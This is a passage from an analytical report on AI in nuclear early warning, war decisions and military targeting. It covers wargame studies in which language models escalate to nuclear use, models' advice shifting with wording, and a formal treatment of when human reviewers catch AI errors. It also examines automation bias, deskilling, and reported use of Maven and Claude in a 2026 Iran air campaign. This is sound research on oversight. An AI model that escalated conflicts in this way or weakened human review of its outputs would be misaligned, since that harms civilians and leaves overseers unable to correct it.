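| Payne, with a deadline | Whoever is behind at the deadline loses | All 8 games |
| Payne, without a deadline | There is nearly always another turn | 1 of 6 games |
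| Jensen and colleagues | One choice from five in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

These rates are not directly comparable, because a long game offers more chances to cross the threshold than a single question does. Even so, one model's rates ranged from under 2% to 100%, which suggests that the results depend mostly on the scenario the researchers set up. The available options also affect the results. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models tend to avoid extreme options when they have an intermediate one.

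In Payne's game, the models' forecasts of their opponent's next move could be checked against what the opponent did. Claude came within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Gemini 51%. But all the conventional options lie between 3 and 100 points, so a forecast of a formal protest (3) would count as within 50 points even if the opponent raided the border (50). The forecasts also failed just before deadlines, when accuracy mattered most. Claude and Gemini expected restraint from GPT-5.2 because it had shown restraint before, but it escalated sharply. The opponents were also all models, so the results don't show how well the models would predict a human leader.

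The experiments are good evidence that a model's advice in a crisis can change when the question is reworded, translated or repeated. They can't show whether its judgement is better or worse than a president's.

### From warning to launch order

AI is more likely to affect the steps before a nuclear launch order than the launch itself, which no government proposes to leave to a language model. People have very little time to complete those steps. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time or less.

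In the American system, satellites give the first warning by detecting a rocket's heat within about a minute of launch. Ground radars can confirm the missile some minutes later, once it rises above their horizon. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), this detection and tracking is already partly automated. Better image recognition could more reliably distinguish a missile from a forest fire or a satellite launch.

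Next, officers at the North American warning centre in Colorado assess whether the attack is real and state how confident they are. An AI system could combine the satellite and radar signals with intelligence reports, such as whether enemy leaders have gone to their bunkers, and propose a confidence level. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will arrive first in early-warning sensors and in decision-support tools like this.

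If the threat looks real, the Pentagon's command centre sets up a conference call in which senior commanders describe the attack and the prepared response options to the president. At this stage, a language model could write the summary, estimate the casualties from each option, or predict how the enemy would react. The president then decides alone, and no adviser has a veto. To give the order, the president reads out an identifying code, the command centre sends a coded message, and the crews launch. Software could help route the message or check that it is genuine.

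Detecting an attack, assessing it and sending the order take up most of the half hour before enemy warheads land on the missile silos. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide. Faster and more accurate software could lengthen that time, which is the best argument for using it. The benefit would be lost if commanders responded by expecting a faster answer.

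Real attacks are so rare that a warning is hard to interpret even when the software is very good. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%. A president who has been told that the system is "99% accurate" could easily think the chance is 99%.

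### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were already bad, and three weeks earlier Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false, although his screens showed it at the highest level of reliability. No missiles came, and investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite had detected as rocket flames.

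Petrov's refusal drew on knowledge that the computer did not use. He thought that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He distrusted the system, which he knew was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. He weighed the alarm against how likely such an attack was in the first place, the step that turns 99% into 9% in the example above. He also accepted the personal risk of being wrong. His report kept a false warning from going up the chain of command with his endorsement, in a month when Soviet leaders might have believed it.

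The Petrov case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. He did not control any missiles. If he had passed the warning on, generals and political leaders would still have had to decide whether to act on it, and they might have waited for radar confirmation. He later told the BBC that he was never completely sure, and that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. If he was right about them, it was lucky that a man of his temperament was on duty, and a rule that a human must check each warning would not have been enough.

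The Petrov case also doesn't prove that people outperform modern software. A programmer could have built his doubts about a five-missile attack into the system, and a better system might not have mistaken clouds for missiles. His reasoning could also have failed, because a small strike aimed at the Soviet leadership might well have begun with a few missiles. Petrov is famous because he was right, and a case in which an officer dismissed a real attack would support relying on the machine.

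Another false alarm occurred in November 1979, when American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into them. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and stood down. This safeguard worked because the sensors gave them evidence that had not passed through the faulty computer. If one AI system combined all the sensor data before anyone saw it, an officer in Petrov's position would have less evidence for judging whether an alarm was real.

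### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel, seven of the nine, have promised in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The best-known promise came on 16 November 2024, when President Biden met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Peru. The White House statement, quoted in Firstpost's *Biden, Xi agree humans, not AI, should dictate nuclear weapon use* (2024), affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never said this before. The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's software.

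American law followed a month later. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, a statement of policy, says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the section, explains that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. A bill outlined in *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, would go further and prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

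These texts protect human control over the final order, but a president could comply with all of them while freely choosing to retaliate against an attack that exists only in a faulty AI assessment. Britain, France and the United States made a broader joint promise in 2022, to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that the Biden administration repeated this position in 2024. "Informing" covers the warning and the assessment, but the promise is still vague, because an officer who reads out a confidence level from a screen is arguably "involved" without being able to tell whether it is right.

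In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that would have covered more of the process. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems as a whole, including any that contain AI. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. China did not vote against it, but the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea did, so most of the states that would have had to change anything rejected it.

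Russia's position is the least clear. Jensen and colleagues include it among the seven, but it inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which former officers have described as a way to retaliate if an attack killed the leadership. By their accounts, the system would pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost. People would still take the last step, but the system would determine whether the conditions for giving them that authority had been met.

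States also have a reason to prefer automation. In *Out of the loop again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments on how people respond to automated nuclear threats. According to Payne, they found that such threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. When a person is in control, an enemy can hope that person will lose their nerve. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, a state that promises human control gives up some bargaining power, and governments may be tempted to keep such promises vague.

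The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) warns that AI is already entering nuclear systems without adequate safeguards, and calls on every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems. Such reviews could cover the assessment, which the promises mostly leave out. For example, they could check whether officers can still see the sensor data without going through the AI system.

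### Advice on whether to go to war

Most decisions to go to war allow more than six minutes. Governments may deliberate for months, with intelligence agencies, cabinets and sometimes parliaments taking part. This gives officials more time to question the software, but its output can also influence the deliberations at more stages.

Most writing on military AI deals with how wars are fought. Toni Erskine, a political theorist at the Australian National University, has done much to make the decision to go to war a subject of its own. In *AI and the decision to go to war*, Erskine and Miller (2024) expect AI to influence that decision by advising leaders or by responding automatically to an attack. They worry that machines will displace human judgement, that leaders will defer to them too readily, and that opaque advice will undermine the legitimacy of a war. They also ask whether AI would worsen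 or correct the failings of the organisations that advise leaders.

Johnson imagines the automatic route in a scenario for the European Leadership Network, set during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027. Chinese drones lose contact with their controllers and attack an American aircraft carrier without an order. The United States bombs a Chinese naval base in response, and China detonates a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near Hawaii. No leader in the story decides to start a war between the two countries. The scenario shows how leaders could face a decision about retaliation after software had in effect made the decision to fight, though as fiction it isn't evidence of how likely that is.

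In *Before algorithmic Armageddon* (2024), Erskine identifies two subtler risks of using AI to advise leaders. Leaders may feel less responsible for a choice because they treat the machine as if it could bear responsibility. They may also treat a prediction of attack as permission to use force, although the law on self-defence generally requires an attack to have happened or to be imminent. For example, a system might give an 80% chance that a neighbour will invade within two years. Even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, one in five wars started on that basis would be against a country that was not going to invade. Nobody would find out which ones, because the war would prevent anyone from seeing what the neighbour would have done.

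This second risk grows as the software improves. Programs that match skilled forecasters on public events are worth consulting, and a leader who ignores them may look irresponsible. They could also prevent wars. In February 2022 the Russian leadership seems to have expected Ukraine to collapse within days, and officials may have been afraid to say otherwise. A program could have given a less optimistic estimate, because fear for a career would not have affected its output.

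It would have helped only if the leadership had asked an open question and accepted the answer. When a model's advice changes with the wording of the question, or from one run to the next, officials can easily use it selectively. An official who wants a war could repeat the question until the model gave an answer that supported one, then show the cabinet only that answer. Officials have always been able to choose their evidence, but the final document would now look like a machine's impartial assessment.

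Parliaments would find it hard to challenge a probability from a classified AI model. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons, and members of parliament could argue about particular claims in it. They approved the war, and the central claims proved false. Inquiries could later trace those claims to the intelligence agents and analysts behind them. With a model's probability, members would have less to argue about, and an inquiry would have less to trace unless somebody had saved the prompts and every answer.

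## What a human reviewer adds when the machine judges better

Usually one reviewer checks each strike, and armed forces expect that person to catch the machine's mistakes. The reviewer may still help even if the software is right more often. An editor can find errors in a book that the editor could not have written, and an officer who is worse than the software at finding targets may still be good at spotting the bad ones on its list. Whether the review helps depends on how many bad recommendations the reviewer stops, how many good ones the reviewer also stops, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

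### When a review helps

Call a recommendation valid if someone who knew all the facts would order the strike. Let p be the share of recommendations that are valid, q the share of invalid ones that the reviewer stops, and f the share of valid ones that the reviewer stops by mistake. A commander who approves everything decides correctly in a share p of cases. With a reviewer, the share of correct decisions is

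p(1 − f) + (1 − p)q

The review gains (1 − p)q from the bad strikes it prevents and loses pf from the good ones. It therefore raises accuracy only if

q/f > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of valid recommendations for each invalid one. If p were 0.97, the share of the best tool's plans that were workable in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, q/f would have to exceed about 32. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for targets. A reviewer who stops half of the invalid recommendations and only 5% of the valid ones has a ratio of 10. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop 15 of the 30 invalid ones and 48 or 49 of the 970 valid ones, lowering accuracy from 97% to about 93.7%.

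Armed forces already accept this reasoning for some tasks. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the best angle for clearing the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still watches closely and remains responsible. But a catapult launch is much more repeatable than a strike, so the Navy knows far more about how well the flight computer performs than it would about an AI used for strike decisions.

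The calculation so far treats bombing the wrong house as no worse than leaving a radar standing. Few people would agree, since an air force can often attack the radar the next day. Suppose a wrong strike is 50 times as bad as a missed valid one. The condition becomes q/f > p/(50(1 − p)), and the threshold drops from 32 to about 0.65. The same reviewer now nearly halves the expected harm per recommendation, from 1.5 to 0.8, where 1 is the harm of missing a valid strike.

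| Policy, for 1,000 recommendations | Wrong strikes | Valid strikes refused | Correct decisions | Cost per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 30 | 0 | 97% | 1.50 |
| Reviewer with q = 50%, f = 5% | 15 | 48.5 | 93.7% | 0.80 |
| Reviewer with q = 5%, f = 5% | 28.5 | 48.5 | 92.3% | 1.47 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 970 | 3% | 0.97 |

Because the threshold is below 1, even an officer who refused strikes at random would reduce the total harm from errors, since q and f would be equal and their ratio would be 1. This happens because, with these figures, refusing every strike does less harm than approving every strike. A useful reviewer therefore also has to do better than refusing every strike. With f at 5%, that means stopping more than about 39% of the invalid recommendations.

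The result depends heavily on the figure of 50, which is invented. No experiment could determine the true figure, because it is a judgement about how much military gain would justify the risk of killing the wrong people. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this kind of judgement to become more valuable as prediction gets easier. On a ship with a missile approaching, wrongly holding fire may be the worse mistake, since it could kill the crew.

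Better software also weakens the case for review. A reviewer might be 10 times as likely to block a wrong strike as a correct one. Even if a wrong strike does 50 times as much harm as a blocked correct one, that reviewer does more harm than good once the software is right more than about 99.8% of the time. An armed force would then do better to use its people elsewhere in the process.

### Reviewers who see only the machine's data

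The value of q depends on what the reviewer can see, so it is not fixed for a given reviewer. For example, software might label a building as a command post because of a database entry from years ago, when the building is now a clinic. A diligent officer who opens the same database will find the same entry, which will appear to confirm the recommendation however closely the officer examines it.

A small extension of the formula makes this more precise. Let s be the share of invalid recommendations whose fault shows somewhere on the reviewer's screen, such as a bomb that can't destroy the target. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of these. The remaining invalid recommendations look exactly like valid ones, so the reviewer stops them only as often as valid ones, at the rate f. Then

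q = 0.6s + f(1 − s)

If four in five faults are visible and f is 5%, q is 49%. If only one in five is visible, q drops to 16%. If none is, q equals f, and the review is no better than chance. The result, shown in the table's third row, is a review that takes a great deal of effort and hardly reduces the number of wrong strikes.

Better software will probably make s smaller, because developers can most easily fix the mistakes that people can see. An officer who knows the weather can catch a mistake like the one in DASH-2, where the software chose an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Once developers have removed such errors, a larger share of the rest will come from bad data, and a reviewer who sees only the same data will catch few of them.

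Evidence that has not passed through the software can restore q. It might be a call to soldiers who can see the building, an image from a separate sensor, or general knowledge, such as Petrov's belief that an American attack would not begin with five missiles. The first question The Cove proposes for legal officers, whether they hold independent evidence, is a good one for this reason. Gathering such evidence takes time, so a reviewer with only seconds per target is unlikely to have any.

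Research on oversight outside the armed forces has reached similar conclusions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding possible tasks for a human overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. To intervene at all, the overseer needs the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. The paper warns that bad arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

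Wilson, Swana and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" in *Humanwashing* (2026). They think companies and officials use it to reassure people, much as polluters use green slogans, and urge readers to ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has shown it. For strike reviews, a good answer would include estimates of q and f, but no armed force seems to have published either.

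### Experiments that combine people and AI

Civilian experiments give some idea of how well people correct a machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares them using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

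People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in a strike review.

One of these experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. In two of them, the AI was right 73% of the time:

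| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, and more if they also changed some of its right answers to wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more mistakes than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, the comparison with an editor is too optimistic, because the officers best able to catch the software's mistakes would usually be those who are nearly as good as it is at the task.

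The average loss may be less stable than it looks, although it reappears in newer work. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about the difficulty of overseeing AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second review in *AutoAnalysis*, covering only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents did most of the searching and reading. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

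That second number comes from only 171 results, because few of the experiments measured the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern matches the 2024 one, even though the two reviews share hardly any studies. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They treat this as something to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

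These experiments generally score performance on accuracy, quality or speed. They are relevant to the calculation in which accuracy falls from 97% to 93.7%, but much less so to the one in which a wrong strike is 50 times as bad as a missed one. Most of them would count a review as a failure if it prevented half of all wrong strikes but also refused many valid ones. They are strong evidence against assuming that human review makes decisions more accurate, but weak evidence about whether review is worthwhile when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

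Crowdworkers sorting hotel reviews also don't represent professionals well, and medicine offers closer parallels. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that did much better than they did. The trial didn't measure why, but the physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions.

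Results were better in breast screening. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. The trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so it shows that AI helped the radiologists but not whether the radiologists improved on the AI. Sánchez suggests that the results differ because some outputs are easier to check than others. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

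Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it seems plausible, and it would matter for targeting. An officer can look at an image and judge whether the object under the trees is a tank. But if the software infers from phone records that a man belongs to an armed group, the officer may have to repeat most of the analysis to check it.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Psychologists have named the two ways a reviewer can fail, and the same person can be prone to both. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag, lowers q. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right, raises f.

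Sánchez also reviews an experiment on automation bias in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, which shows that long experience is only a partial defence. These figures don't predict what happens in a clinic, because real products err much less often and no patient's health was at stake in the experiment.

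Missing warnings can do as much damage as wrong ones. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. An officer used to seeing nearby schools and hospitals marked on the map could likewise assume that bombing an unmarked building would not harm civilians.

Training doesn't reliably stop bad AI advice from misleading people. In a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given some deliberately wrong AI suggestions reasoned worse than those given only unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. The problem may not be limited to AI advice. When researchers attributed the same bad advice to either an AI or a human expert, it harmed physicians' accuracy about equally.

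Good software seems to make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. So as p rises, the reviewer needs a higher ratio of q to f to be useful, but is likely to have a lower one.

Until recently hardly anybody had measured these effects in people with military training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured them in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and in a comparison group of 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human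 analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment randomised whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in training.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, and after adjusting for practice scores and other differences between the groups, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%. By either measure, cadets were less than half as likely to switch to wrong advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a machine or a person, which is roughly how a sensible reviewer should behave.

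The results on aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But they counted everyone who kept their answer after receiving correct advice as rejecting it, even if their answer was already correct. Since the advice was right in about half of the trials, 44% of all trials is nearly nine in ten of those with correct advice. The cadets had been right 77% of the time during practice, so many of them presumably already agreed with the advice. The true rejection rate must be lower, but the published counts aren't detailed enough to calculate it.

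The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. Trust in AI advice could easily have changed in that time, even though, as Kahn and colleagues point out, telling aircraft apart doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, for a little course credit, and none was yet an officer. The experiment also can't separate the effect of West Point's training from that of its admissions.

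For strike reviews, the larger problem is that about half the advice was wrong. People stay alert to an adviser like that, and ten rounds are too few for them to grow complacent. A targeting system that was right 97% of the time over several months would test a different kind of vigilance. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer usually sees the recommendation first. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement beforehand might therefore make them more independent, although it would use some of the time the software saves.

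### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Two disasters are the standard military examples of these failures, and both are more complicated than they are usually made out to be. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people on board died, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case in which the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output.

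The official inquiry supports a weaker version of that story. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Aegis did measure altitude, and its recordings show the airliner climbing throughout, although the ship's crew told their captain that it was descending towards them.

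The mistake began a few minutes earlier, when an operator picked up a military identification code and attached it to the airliner. The operator's equipment was still set to listen at Bandar Abbas, the Iranian airport that Flight 655 had just left, so the code probably came from another aircraft on the ground there. The crew concluded that an F-14 fighter was approaching. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats and had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend.

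As the aircraft came closer, a crew member began calling out a falling altitude, although the display in front of him would have shown it rising. Navy medical experts attributed this to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the reports without glancing at his own console. The ship's large screens didn't show altitude. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

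The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the combat system had been his only source of information. Crowe doubted that the altitude reports were decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. Either way, the officers on the Vincennes relied on a person's false report instead of an instrument's correct reading, and each officer in the chain trusted the one before. None of them considered a machine's advice and rejected it. An extra reviewer who relied on the same spoken reports would not have helped, but one who checked the altitude reading might have.

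The opposite failure happened in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a US Patriot missile battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Another Patriot later shot down a US Navy F-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified the aircraft as attacking missiles. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

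That trust had some basis. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny error rate would produce some terrible mistakes. If we count only these eleven targets, nine were valid, so p was about 82%, and a reviewer would have raised accuracy if q was more than 4.5 times f. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which nearly every target would have been real. The value of p thus depends on the surroundings as well as the software, so a system that was accurate in one war may be less accurate in the next.

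However, the crews had little evidence to justify overruling the machine. The equipment for telling friend from foe performed very badly, and a battery could be almost cut off from the other radars in the region. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so even a reviewer with no extra information could have helped by delaying. But delay is dangerous if the target really is a missile, and commanders in 2003 feared chemical warheads.

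The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions. It also called for better identification equipment and better links between air defence systems. Without those improvements, more control would have helped only a little, because operators would still have judged the software's classification by its own display.

### Loss of skill

Officers learn to recognise a doubtful target by developing targets themselves, so even good reviewers may lose the ability to notice the software's mistakes if it does that work for years. One US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had once taken 2,000, which left far fewer people with the chance to learn. Nobody seems to have measured this loss of skill in a military headquarters, but researchers have looked for it in medicine.

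In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Their clinics introduced software that marks these growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In these unassisted examinations, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

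The study covered 1,443 unassisted examinations, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. But the doctors did not work with and without the software in random order, and Sánchez points out that the patient mix or the season could have changed between the two periods. Doctors may also have used the software for the patients most likely to have growths, leaving the unassisted group with patients less likely to have them. That would have lowered the detection rate even if the doctors had lost no skill.

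A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their performance afterwards was about the same as before.

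The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian results are compatible with a moderate decline among experienced doctors, and they exclude the smallest growths, which are among those this kind of software helps most to find. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it. The risk of such a decline is probably greatest where software is much better than its users and they rely on it constantly, which is also where armed forces most want to use it.

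Even a modest decline could matter. If the reviewer in the earlier example lost a fifth of the ability to catch invalid strikes, as the Polish doctors may have with growths, q would fall from 50% to about 40%, and the expected cost per recommendation would rise from 0.80 to about 0.95, almost the same as the cost of refusing every strike. The headquarters might not notice, because the reviewer would still approve most recommendations, and most of them would still be right.

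## AI targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign and the time left for review

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, relied on AI to handle targets so quickly that there was little time to review each one. On the first day an American missile apparently hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, and more than 150 people died, most of them children. The strike is the most closely reported case so far of a wrong target in a campaign that used AI, although most of the details come from unnamed officials.

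### What Maven and Claude did

On 12 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described part of the software's role at a Palantir conference. He said the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association, he said Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven*, likens the display to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Each dot on the map is labelled with its coordinates, what is there, and whether it is friend or foe.

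Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which ran the campaign. He said that AI tools did in seconds what used to take hours or days, but that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report, quotes him. It also cites unnamed people, who said that Maven suggested targets during planning for the war, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Two people said that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

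Claude's exact role is uncertain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The New York Times (2026) described a narrower role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference matters only if officers discarded many of those points, because if they adopted nearly all of them, Claude was choosing targets in practice. Nobody has published the share they adopted.

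Reports that AI "generated" the targets probably also exaggerate how many were new. The United States had been preparing targets for a war with Iran for decades, and Israeli intelligence supplied many of the locations on the lists. Much of the software's work was presumably finding existing records, combining them with newer information and putting them in order.

### Minutes per target

Central Command used Claude and Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes, or about 342 a day. They also cite Manson's book for a higher figure of 5,000 targets in a single day. (Strikes and targets are different counts, because one target may need several strikes.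 Israel said it had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by mid-March.)

Suppose 20 reviewers are on duty at all times, which takes about 60 people in eight-hour shifts. Together they have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes a day. The table shows how many minutes that leaves for each target, and how many a single officer would have if they had to approve every target and worked 24 hours a day.

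| Targets per day | Time per target with 20 reviewers | Time per target for one approving officer |
|---|---|---|
| 342 | 84 minutes | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| 1,000 | 29 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 | under 6 minutes | 17 seconds |

The right-hand column matters because fewer people approve targets than analyse them. A former senior defence official told the Post that a three-star commander usually signs off targets. No commander can study 1,000 files in a day, so at this pace commanders almost have to approve targets in batches and trust that their subordinates have checked each one.

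The figure of 20 reviewers is an illustration, and 29 minutes is not an estimate of how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. Staff could have reviewed many of the first day's targets weeks earlier and then only checked that nothing had changed. A missile launcher that appeared that morning would have received much less review time than the average. The calculation is more useful for working out how many reviewers a given pace requires. To give every target an hour, Central Command would have needed about 42 reviewers on duty at all times for 1,000 targets a day, and about 208 for 5,000.

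### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy, and its building had once been part of the base. A fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The walls were painted blue and pink. By 2017, Google Earth showed an outdoor play area. Reuters found that the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

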